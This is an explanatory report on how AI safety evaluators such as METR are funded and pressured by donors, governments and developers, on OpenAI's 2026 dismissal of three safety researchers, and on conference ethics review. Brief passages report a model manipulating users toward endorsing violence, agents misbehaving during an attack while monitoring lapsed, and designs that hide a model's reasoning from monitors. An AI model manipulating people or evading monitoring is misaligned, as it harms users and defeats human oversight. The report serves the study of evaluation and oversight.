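METR takes no payment for its work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so donors pay most of its researchers' salaries. Other evaluators and safety researchers depend on money from governments, developers or private investors. All of these sources can influence the research, and even free access to a model can make an evaluator dependent on the model's developer. The best measurements of how money changes findings come from medicine and pollution control.

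### Donors

In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It had received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, though the two figures are not directly comparable because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR had asked for much less than it raised. Its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) suggested about $5 million for each of its three main areas of work in 2026, or $15 million in total.

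METR's listed supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. It refuses money from AI companies and donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. The published rule does not mention investors, who may also profit when a developer does well.

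Funding also affects whom an evaluator can hire. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, writes that the organization needs people who might otherwise work for AI developers, and that rising pay at those companies makes its recruitment depend partly on fundraising.

Some donations let the researchers choose what to work on. Donations to METR through the website every.org are unrestricted, according to METR's *Why donate?*, so METR can spend them on whatever seems most urgent, such as investigating an incident. Other grants pay for specific work. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, describes a $500,000 grant to the nonprofit FAR.AI for tests of whether models manipulate people. FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused when asked directly. Founders Pledge thought the EU AI Office lacked the capacity to enforce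 its own rules on such risks, and FAR.AI was developing the new tests for a consortium serving that office, so private donors were paying for part of the enforcement of a public law.

One donor can matter more than hundreds of others. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that its December campaign raised $3.4 million of its $6 million goal. MIRI later received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, nearly three times what the campaign raised. A researcher who hopes for another gift of that size has a reason to avoid displeasing the donor, even if the donor sets no conditions.

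Donors may also have opinions about what an evaluation should find. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk. Such donors might be more willing to fund an evaluator that finds serious danger, while a developer would usually prefer a finding that its model is safe. This is a reason to look for bias in both directions, though Infobae gives no example of a donor changing a result.

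### The Alignment Project's terms

The Alignment Project is a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. UK AISI launched it in July 2025 with governments, charities and companies. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts its total funding at £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners. The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, and the fund paid for 60, including a project by economists at Yale and MIT on rules and incentives for controlling AI.

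Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) publishes the contract for the grants it funds. The other funders may use different terms for theirs. The main conditions in DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement* and AISI's instructions to applicants are as follows.

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Topic | Research that contributes to AI alignment and control |
| Size and length | Usually £50,000 to £1 million, over a recommended four to six months |
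| Payment | Monthly, after the recipient has done the work and paid for it |
| Reporting | Monthly performance reports and a final report |
| Ending the grant early | 30 working days' notice, without anyone having broken the terms |
| Commercial work | The funded project may not be an economic activity or subsidise one |
| Negotiation | None |

Payment in arrears is hardest on small organisations. Suppose a nonprofit wins £300,000 for six months and spends £50,000 a month. It claims its first month's costs in the middle of the second month, and DSIT has up to 30 days to pay after approving the claim. Even if DSIT approves the claim at once, the nonprofit could have spent about £125,000 before any money arrives. A university can usually cover such a gap, but a new evaluator may not be able to. UK AISI's *How to apply* allows one payment in advance, but only in exceptional circumstances.

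The agreement also defines confidential information to include information the researchers develop during the project. It defines "publication" as any announcement or comment by the recipient about the funded work or the department. These definitions do not restrict publication by themselves, but the clauses that use them may. A researcher who wants to publish quickly should check those clauses before signing, because she cannot negotiate them.

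AISI also helps shape the research before anyone pays for it. Shortlisted applicants spend four weeks revising their proposals with a research sponsor from AISI. A panel independent of these sponsors then assesses the revised proposals. The help is probably valuable to a mathematician who is new to AI safety, but it may steer her project towards AISI's interests.

Pooling the money weakens any one company's influence, since OpenAI's contribution is only a fifth of the total. But each company keeps some influence, because UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. The fund's topic matters more than this influence, because developers can support such research generously without paying anyone to examine their conduct. The fund is for research on reducing the risks of misaligned AI, and a proposal to check whether OpenAI follows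 its own safety framework would be hard to fit in.

Recipients also cannot count on a second grant. When AISI announced the 60 projects, it expected to open another round in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later stated that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. Because the recommended project length is four to six months, researchers may have to look for new funding almost as soon as they have hired staff.

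### Developers' money and free access

Developers also pay for outside research through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in 2023. That October, they and several philanthropists started its AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. The fund supports independent researchers, with an emphasis on new ways of testing models. As with the Alignment Project, researchers deal with a fund instead of a single company, but much of the money still comes from the companies whose models they may test.

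Direct fees tie evaluators more closely to developers, and the contracts are rarely public. The fee for evaluation may be only part of the relationship, as with Anthropic and Accenture. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Accenture already worked with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. Neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release about the evaluation. It is unclear whether the Illinois ban on financial interests between developers and auditors would cover such a partnership.

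*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares this kind of dependence to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it. Andersen ignored signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed. The paper also warns about evaluators who rely on one customer, own shares in a developer or hope to work for it later. An evaluator that could lose other business from a developer has more reason to be lenient, though nobody has accused Accenture of overlooking anything at Anthropic.

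Investors can connect evaluators to developers too. In April 2025 Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's four outside evaluators, announced $50 million from investors that included Anthropic. OpenAI has therefore given access to a company that its main rival invested in. Anthropic's principle that evaluators should not hold shares in the companies they evaluate does not address developers holding shares in evaluators. A company with investors must also eventually make a profit, and developers are the largest customers for many services of this kind.

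METR avoids fees and investors but uses free tokens from the companies it evaluates. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, it acknowledged that these tokens and its access to unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it works in a building that hosts some of the companies' staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with staff at the companies.

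Tokens are easier to replace than access to unreleased models. With $71 million in commitments, METR could buy a great deal of computing on models that anyone can use, but it cannot buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses to provide it.

METR says this need for access affected its report on four developers in early 2026. It let each company withdraw without public notice at any time before approving the release of its non-public information. It challenged redactions only when they seemed important enough. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although these would have helped anyone deciding which developer needed the most scrutiny. METR stands by its conclusions, but its account documents a case in which access influenced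 an evaluator that had accepted no fee.

Developers control how long outside evaluators have with a model, as well as their access to it. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. NPR reports that SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then received only four days. Donations to SecureBio could not have extended that time. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, the same as the guideline in the EU's Code of Practice. SecureBio's four days do not prove that OpenAI broke the Code, since other evaluators may have had longer.

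### What medicine shows about sponsorship

In medicine, researchers have compared thousands of studies with different sponsors. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, collected 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 studies with other sponsors found that a drug worked, the first ratio would imply about 64 out of 100 manufacturers' studies. The evidence on harmful side effects was too imprecise to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

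The sponsored studies' methods were not obviously worse, and their blinding (preventing patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment) was better. But their conclusions matched their results less often than in other studies. A checklist of good methods might therefore miss a sponsor's influence. A sponsor can also choose a weak rival treatment for comparison or leave a disappointing study unpublished.

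Lundh and colleagues could not assign sponsors at random, so some of the difference may arise without any bias if companies pay mainly for trials of products they already expect to work. The consistent pattern is still good reason for suspicion and far stronger evidence than anecdotes about individual studies.

The effect sizes do not carry over to AI. Drug trials usually ask whether a treatment works better than an alternative, and regulators and journals have long-established rules for them. AI evaluators use newer methods and often disagree about what a result means. It is also less clear which result a developer wants. A finding that a model is extremely good at hacking may alarm regulators but impress customers.

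The ways sponsors influence research in other fields probably apply to AI evaluation too. A developer can narrow the question, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a smaller scope than METR had proposed. It can also limit publication, as Anthropic can for SecureBio and other evaluators in its lowest tier. Neither requires falsifying a test, so readers need to know who chose the question and who approved the report, as well as who paid.

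### Proposals to separate evaluators from developers

Developers could pay into a common fund instead of hiring evaluators themselves. Koivula and Tlaie point to a precedent in Germany, where a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV system, which now inspects products from cars to medical devices. The boiler owners had a strong reason to pay, because an explosion could destroy their own factories. An AI developer may not bear most of the damage its model causes, so a voluntary fund may stay too small.

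A compulsory levy on developers' revenue would solve that problem. At 0.1 percent, it would raise $20 million a year from a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, more than METR sought for its three main areas of work in 2026. The main objection is that the body distributing the money would gain the power that developers lose. If it favoured one kind of test, evaluators would have little reason to develop others, and developers would lobby it to favour tests they expected to pass.

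Another proposal is for a third party to assign evaluators to developers, and a field experiment on pollution auditing supports it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which took place in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

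The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment alone achieved. AI evaluations are also harder to check than smoke measurements, which a second auditor can repeat at the same chimney, because competent evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer. The main practical objection to random assignment is a shortage of suitable people. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Random assignment could send a biology specialist to assess cyberattacks, so an assigning body would have to choose from the small group of experts in each field, many of whom have worked for the developers.

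Governments could pay evaluators directly, as Britain does through AISI. Public funding frees researchers from having to please a customer but exposes them to political decisions. White House officials stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and Britain's DSIT can change its research priorities when a grant of only a few months ends. Public money is safer for research when the funder cannot suppress results and commits funding for several years.

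None of these proposals gives an evaluator the right to access a model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Such a law could have guaranteed SecureBio more than four days with Astra. Developers could object that a fixed period would delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and lawmakers would have to keep revising the required tests as models improved.

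## The OpenAI dismissals and collective action by AI researchers

Outside evaluators learn much of what they know about a developer from its employees. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The company accuses them of mishandling sensitive information. They believe it punished them for their safety work, and they say their former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. AI researchers have tried to influence their employers collectively, through open letters and a joint paper, but they have rarely made a company act.

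### How the dismissals came about

Tomek Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning). He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested OpenAI's models for misaligned behaviour and worked on the same investigation. Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before co-leading OpenAI's programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

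The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in the Hindustan Times. Over the summer, staff at several AI companies discussed new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal urging companies not to build them. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal inside OpenAI. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

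Greenblatt also had an official role as a METR contractor, helping to analyse the logs of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's Slack and the encrypted messaging app Signal.

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI was investigating the leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and, according to Balesni, named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The team found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date of the firings as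 1 October, the day the news broke.

Korbak says OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email.

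### The two accounts

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with outside experts. They addressed the letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI replied the next day that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

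| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They had pressed for safety measures and worked with outside groups | They broke rules on sensitive information more than once |
| Did they pass secrets to outsiders? | Never | They mishandled information, and not only in dealing with an evaluator |
| Were the rules clear? | OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation | Yes |
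| Why does Signal matter? | Deleting messages automatically is basic security practice | It had not approved Signal, though this was not the only reason |
| What about the executive's email? | Wang had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and promptly reported a sensitive email she opened by mistake | The access itself was not a problem |
| Did OpenAI explain its decision? | Only in conversation, with few details | It generally keeps employment matters private |

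Both sides accept that Korbak and Balesni were in contact with outside safety researchers, partly on Signal. OpenAI also endorsed the letter's recommendations, "strongly" agreeing with them in an internal memo sent the day before the letter became public, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

The public still does not know what information OpenAI believes the three mishandled, or who received it. On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI both questions and requested answers by 13 November. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter still described the alleged offence only as some form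 of inappropriate sharing.

The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but the term does not fit very well. A whistleblower usually reveals something the employer wants to hide and claims that the public interest justified it. Korbak, Balesni and Wang deny revealing any secrets and argue that they did their jobs within the rules as they understood them.

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants more public pressure on AI companies, thinks the dismissals were probably pretextual. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he points out that OpenAI fired everyone at the same hour but gave each person a different, weak reason. That is suspicious, but a leak investigation that examines several people's phones and accounts could also find different violations by each person.

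Korbak could properly discuss the Hugging Face logs with Greenblatt, but describing Astra's design to him might have been a serious breach. Once the disappearing messages are gone, neither side can easily prove which he discussed. Greenblatt and the three researchers all deny being the source of any leak to The Information.

Protecting privacy is a weaker reason than usual for OpenAI to stay silent, because the three have discussed their dismissals in public and Balesni has invited the company to send them its concerns in writing. OpenAI could do this without telling the public anything. But an employer that may face a lawsuit has reason to say little even if its evidence is good.

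OpenAI's history has made some former employees less willing to believe it. In April 2024 it fired two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he had also given the board a memo about weak security, and he says human resources gave him a warning for it.

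### Why evaluators depend on employees

A contract can give an evaluator access to a company's records, but the records may not show why something happened. Suppose METR has the complete logs of a test, and a monitoring program raised no alarm for two days. The program may have missed the agents' misbehaviour, or an engineer may have switched it off to make the test run faster. The engineer could quickly tell METR which happened. If she is unsure whether she may answer, she will probably refer METR to a manager or a lawyer, who may know less and reply more cautiously. She is also less likely to volunteer something METR has not thought to ask about.

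According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the *New York Times*, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. An evaluator who saw only the test results might not have known about this exchange.

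Employees who could lose their jobs for breaking an unclear rule will stay well inside it, so the rule restricts them more than its wording requires. Korbak and his co-authors therefore ask OpenAI to "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations". OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with staff, but that rule applies to Apollo, and employees also need to know what they may say.

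Anthropic has given its employees a clearer instruction to share information with METR's embedded team, except in categories such as model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. This protects employees who stay outside those categories. But a new architecture could make a model's reasoning unreadable, the danger that most worried Korbak and Balesni. An Anthropic researcher with the same worry would know what they were allowed to share, but might still be unable to explain the problem to METR.

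The dispute over the Hugging Face investigation was partly about how much outsiders should be allowed to see. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and appointed Korbak to the team working with METR. He was therefore responsible for making the investigation work under rules that he considered too restrictive and that were still changing.

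### How strong the evidence of a chilling effect is

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues had said they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Former OpenAI employees who were not involved also expect the dismissals to silence people. One of them, Pamela Mishkin, argued that embedded evaluation depends on trust between safety researchers, executives and evaluators, according to thezvi. Thezvi also reports that OpenAI's current staff had not commented publicly.

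This is weak evidence. Korbak is in a dispute with the company and is repeating what others told him, and no one has publicly described a specific conversation or experiment that someone abandoned. Current employees may be silent because they are afraid, because lawyers told them to be, or because they think OpenAI was right. The lack of public examples does not count for much either, since frightened employees are unlikely to give reporters any.

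OpenAI can point to its tolerance of harsh opinions. While still employed there, Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. These posts make it less likely that OpenAI fired them simply for their opinions. But an employee who feels free to criticise the company in public could still be afraid to answer an evaluator's question about its models.

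More specifically, the three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but OpenAI kept working with it. METR was among the four organisations with which OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November, although for narrower work than METR had proposed. The dismissals probably did not cause the narrowing. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports Balesni's recollection that outside evaluators were already negotiating for small improvements in access in the week he left, and that the terms sounded far from what Sam Altman had publicly promised.

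The evaluator METR could collect better evidence by recording how many employees at OpenAI and at Anthropic decline an interview or refer its questions to a lawyer. The comparison would be rough, because the two companies have given METR different work, but it would not rely on anyone's memory of what frightened colleagues said.

### The company's case for confidentiality

OpenAI has good reason to worry about leaks. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national charged with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture, according to a court filing described in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. In January a San Francisco jury had convicted a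 former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about Google's AI technology on behalf of China.

Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that its controls had been too loose for years. The company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. AI agents have made this more dangerous because they can search through more code than a human spy could. In July, outside security researchers used a rival's AI model to break into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached that repository. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. In August, it reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security.

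Some secrets also affect safety. If a rival learned how to build a stronger model that reveals less of its reasoning, it might copy the design, and other companies might feel they had to follow. Korbak and his co-authors accept this, and write that The Information's article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for designs that nobody can monitor.

OpenAI was therefore entitled to investigate the leak and to require staff to use approved channels that keep a record. The record would also protect an honest employee who is later accused. But confidentiality is a poor reason for leaving the rules vague or for not telling a dismissed employee what he did wrong. A company can list the subjects that staff may not discuss with evaluators without revealing anything about those subjects.

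### The 2024 letter on the right to warn

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to give up the right to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in 2024, gave up equity so that he could speak freely, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He was one of eight people known for their safety concerns who left the company within a few months.

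In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduces. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism as long as it protected trade secrets. They also asked for protection for people who went public after other channels had failed.

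Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI agreed debate was important and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new safety committee. A hotline that leads back to the company meets only part of the demand. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, members of Congress also asked OpenAI whether it followed the non-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers.

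California's SB 53 has since protected some employees who report dangers, but not those who go to the press, so the letter's most ambitious demand has not been met. The law followed a separate debate about frontier AI, and nobody has shown how much the letter contributed.

*The Open Letter*, from CASMI at Northwestern University, expresses disappointment that the signatories wrote about non-disclosure agreements instead of the dangers of AI. But those agreements limited what the signatories could reveal about the dangers, so it made sense to challenge the agreements first.

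### The 2025 paper on readable reasoning

Balesni and Korbak were lead authors of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper they began with Wang before any of the three took their latest jobs at OpenAI. Their co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The paper argues that a model's written reasoning gives people a rare chance to catch it planning something harmful. Future models might not offer that chance, so the paper asks developers to consider how their design and training choices affect the readability of a model's reasoning.

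The request was reasonable, but it was easy to agree to because a developer could still weigh readability against performance and choose performance. OpenAI invested in measuring how well people could monitor its models and released its tests for others to use. Yet Korbak's later work there included finding out why monitorability had dropped in Astra-class models, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the trend as "unfortunately" negative.

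In a hypothetical example, two developers each have a design that would make their next model 10 percent more capable but make its reasoning unreadable. Each would choose the weaker, readable model if the other did too, but neither wants to do so alone. Without an agreement, both may choose the unreadable design, even if both regret the result.

Companies could escape this by making firm commitments to each other, as Greenblatt and Balesni were proposing in the summer of 2026. But to negotiate such commitments, each side needs to know roughly what the other can build. Balesni had to discuss a sensitive subject with outsiders while keeping his employer's designs secret. Rules that make such discussions too risky for employees also make an industry agreement harder to reach. OpenAI has said that an industry-wide commitment is necessary but has not explained how its staff may now work on one.

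### Pacing the Frontier and Coxon's resignation

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help bring about an international slowdown in AI development so that safety research could catch up. Wang, who had coined the term "pacing", later put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 percent of employees at frontier developers. The signatories included 394 OpenAI employees, compared with the four current employees who had signed the 2024 letter.

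METR's report on the attack came out on 26 August. Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, called it "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". He resigned within days, warning publicly that some AI researchers believed their own products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. The warning spread widely and reached lawmakers. In September, Dario Amodei and Altman endorsed the idea of pacing.

The order of events suggests that the letter alone did not persuade them, since they endorsed the idea about two months after the attack and within about two weeks of Coxon's resignation. By then they also faced METR's findings and worried politicians. We cannot separate these influences with so few events so close together. The resignation is better evidence for the value of publishing evaluations. METR's report about OpenAI helped to change the mind of someone at a rival company, who would have had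 no right to see a confidential version.

### Where employees have leverage

Frontier developers depend on people who are hard to replace, and Wiblin argues that companies fear these people will leave if they decide they are working for the bad guys. OpenAI's employees showed how strong this leverage can be in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. About 95 percent of them signed a letter demanding that he return and the board resign, and Altman was reinstated. But those employees were defending a popular leader and valuable equity. An employee who demands a slowdown may be asking colleagues to let their shares lose value.

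The 2023 revolt also needed almost every employee to take part. If Wang's estimate is right, fewer than 10 percent of frontier developers' employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and signing it did not commit anyone to stop work. A company can continue training its models after losing three safety researchers, or Jacob Coxon alone.

Secrecy can keep employees from objecting to a company's plans. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill. As Wiblin read it, the bill would have overridden most of the Californian, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI and made it very hard for the government to halt dangerous training. He complains that the secrecy gave people inside and outside the company little chance to object. After the draft leaked and drew fierce criticism online, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws. As far as Wiblin could tell,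 it did not promise to let states stop a company from training a model.

Researchers have had more success when an outside authority could make the company bargain. In 2025, former OpenAI employees and independent experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's plan to become a for-profit corporation, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. The attorneys general allowed a restructuring but obtained 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned on the issue, requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. Employees can cite this requirement when they write to the board, as Korbak and his co-authors did, but only the attorneys general can enforce it.

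Those officials also need information from inside the company. On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, and no court has tested the allegations. If Bonta is right, a safety researcher at OpenAI may know what the company left out, and SB 53 could protect her if she told him.

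## Conference rules and professional codes

AI researchers also try to control one another's work through conferences and professional societies. A conference can refuse a paper or demand changes to it, and researchers whose careers depend on publishing have good reason to comply. But conferences usually review research only after the experiments are over, and they have no power over work that nobody submits. A frontier developer that dislikes a conference's rules can publish on its own website instead.

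### GPT-2 and the NeurIPS impact statement

OpenAI set an early example of restraint in publishing AI research, though no conference required it. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This "staged release" gave researchers time to look for dangers, but those without access to the full model could not check OpenAI's claims about it. Others were also free to release similar models, and in August two researchers from Brown University released their own model, which was the same size as the full GPT-2.

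In 2020, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in AI, began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. Under the call for papers, quoted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, NeurIPS could also reject a paper on ethical grounds, regardless of its scientific quality.

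In a survey reported in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020), more than 75 percent of those who had submitted a paper believed that reviewers ignored the statements, and almost 90 percent thought it was unclear how reviewers would judge them. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collected all 1,898 statements and compared them by subject, location and type of institution. It also describes an earlier study of 300 statements, which found that they discussed effects on privacy, jobs and the environment with varying detail and certainty. Such studies do not show whether writing the statements changed the research.

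NeurIPS replaced the statement in 2021 with a checklist that also covered reproducibility and research ethics, according to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022). *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) examined papers that relied on crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks such as labelling data. In 2020, 18 percent of these papers mentioned review by an ethics board and 12 percent disclosed what the workers earned. The new checklist included questions about both, and many more authors then disclosed pay, but other disclosures did not rise significantly. This is only a before-and-after comparison, though it is hard to think of another reason why so many authors would start disclosing pay that year.

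### How often ethics review stops a paper

Ordinary reviewers at NeurIPS can flag a paper for ethics reviewers, who advise the people deciding whether to accept it. In 2020 the ethics reviewers saw only flagged papers with strong technical reviews, but since 2021 they have also advised on those with weaker reviews.

| Year | Papers | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 sent to ethics reviewers | 4 rejected; 7 accepted on conditions |
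| 2021 (main track) | 265 flagged out of 9,122 | 1 rejected; 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 474 flagged out of 10,858 | Ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditions for 4 dataset papers |
| 2023 | 502 flagged out of 13,321 | Not reported |

The number of papers sent for ethics review in 2020 comes from that year's chairs, quoted by Computational Complexity (2021), and the totals for 2022 and 2023 come from NeurIPS (2023). *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) gives an earlier count of 500 for 2022. It reports no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 papers flagged in the main track.

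Reviewers often disagree about which papers have ethical problems. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that two committees separately reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced less than one match on average, so the committees shared some idea of what to flag, but most flags depended on who read the paper. When two ethics reviewers read the same paper, they disagreed about whether it had an ethical issue about 26 percent of the time and agreed that it had none about 35 percent of the time.

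Some of the problems that Bengio and colleagues list arise in safety research, such as publishing an attack on a system in public use without properly warning the organisation responsible. A conference can therefore press a researcher to report a jailbreak before publishing it, even though AI companies may not offer a safe way to report it.

NeurIPS (2026) still describes ethics review as non-disciplinary and reserves rejection for rare, gross violations of its code. But in June 2026, NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would reject 178 position papers, 18.4 percent of those submitted, under its separate policy on AI-written text. The chairs found these papers with detection software, whereas judging an ethical problem usually takes an expert.

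### What authors change after a flag

A paper flagged for ethical concerns and rejected by one conference can be submitted to another, where the reviewers may not know about the flag. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) followed such papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its rejected submissions and their reviews. Of the 2,498 papers flagged between 2022 and 2026, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers matched 446 of these to later public versions and checked whether the authors had addressed the ethical concern.

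Authors had changed nothing relevant in 217 cases, and in another 153 they had mainly changed how they discussed the issue. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 papers, or 17 percent, for example by adding safety tests or removing information that identified people. In 25 cases that the researchers read closely, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Only three authors agreed to interviews. One, who compared peer review to a "coin flip", had rewritten the introduction and abstract but barely touched the methods.

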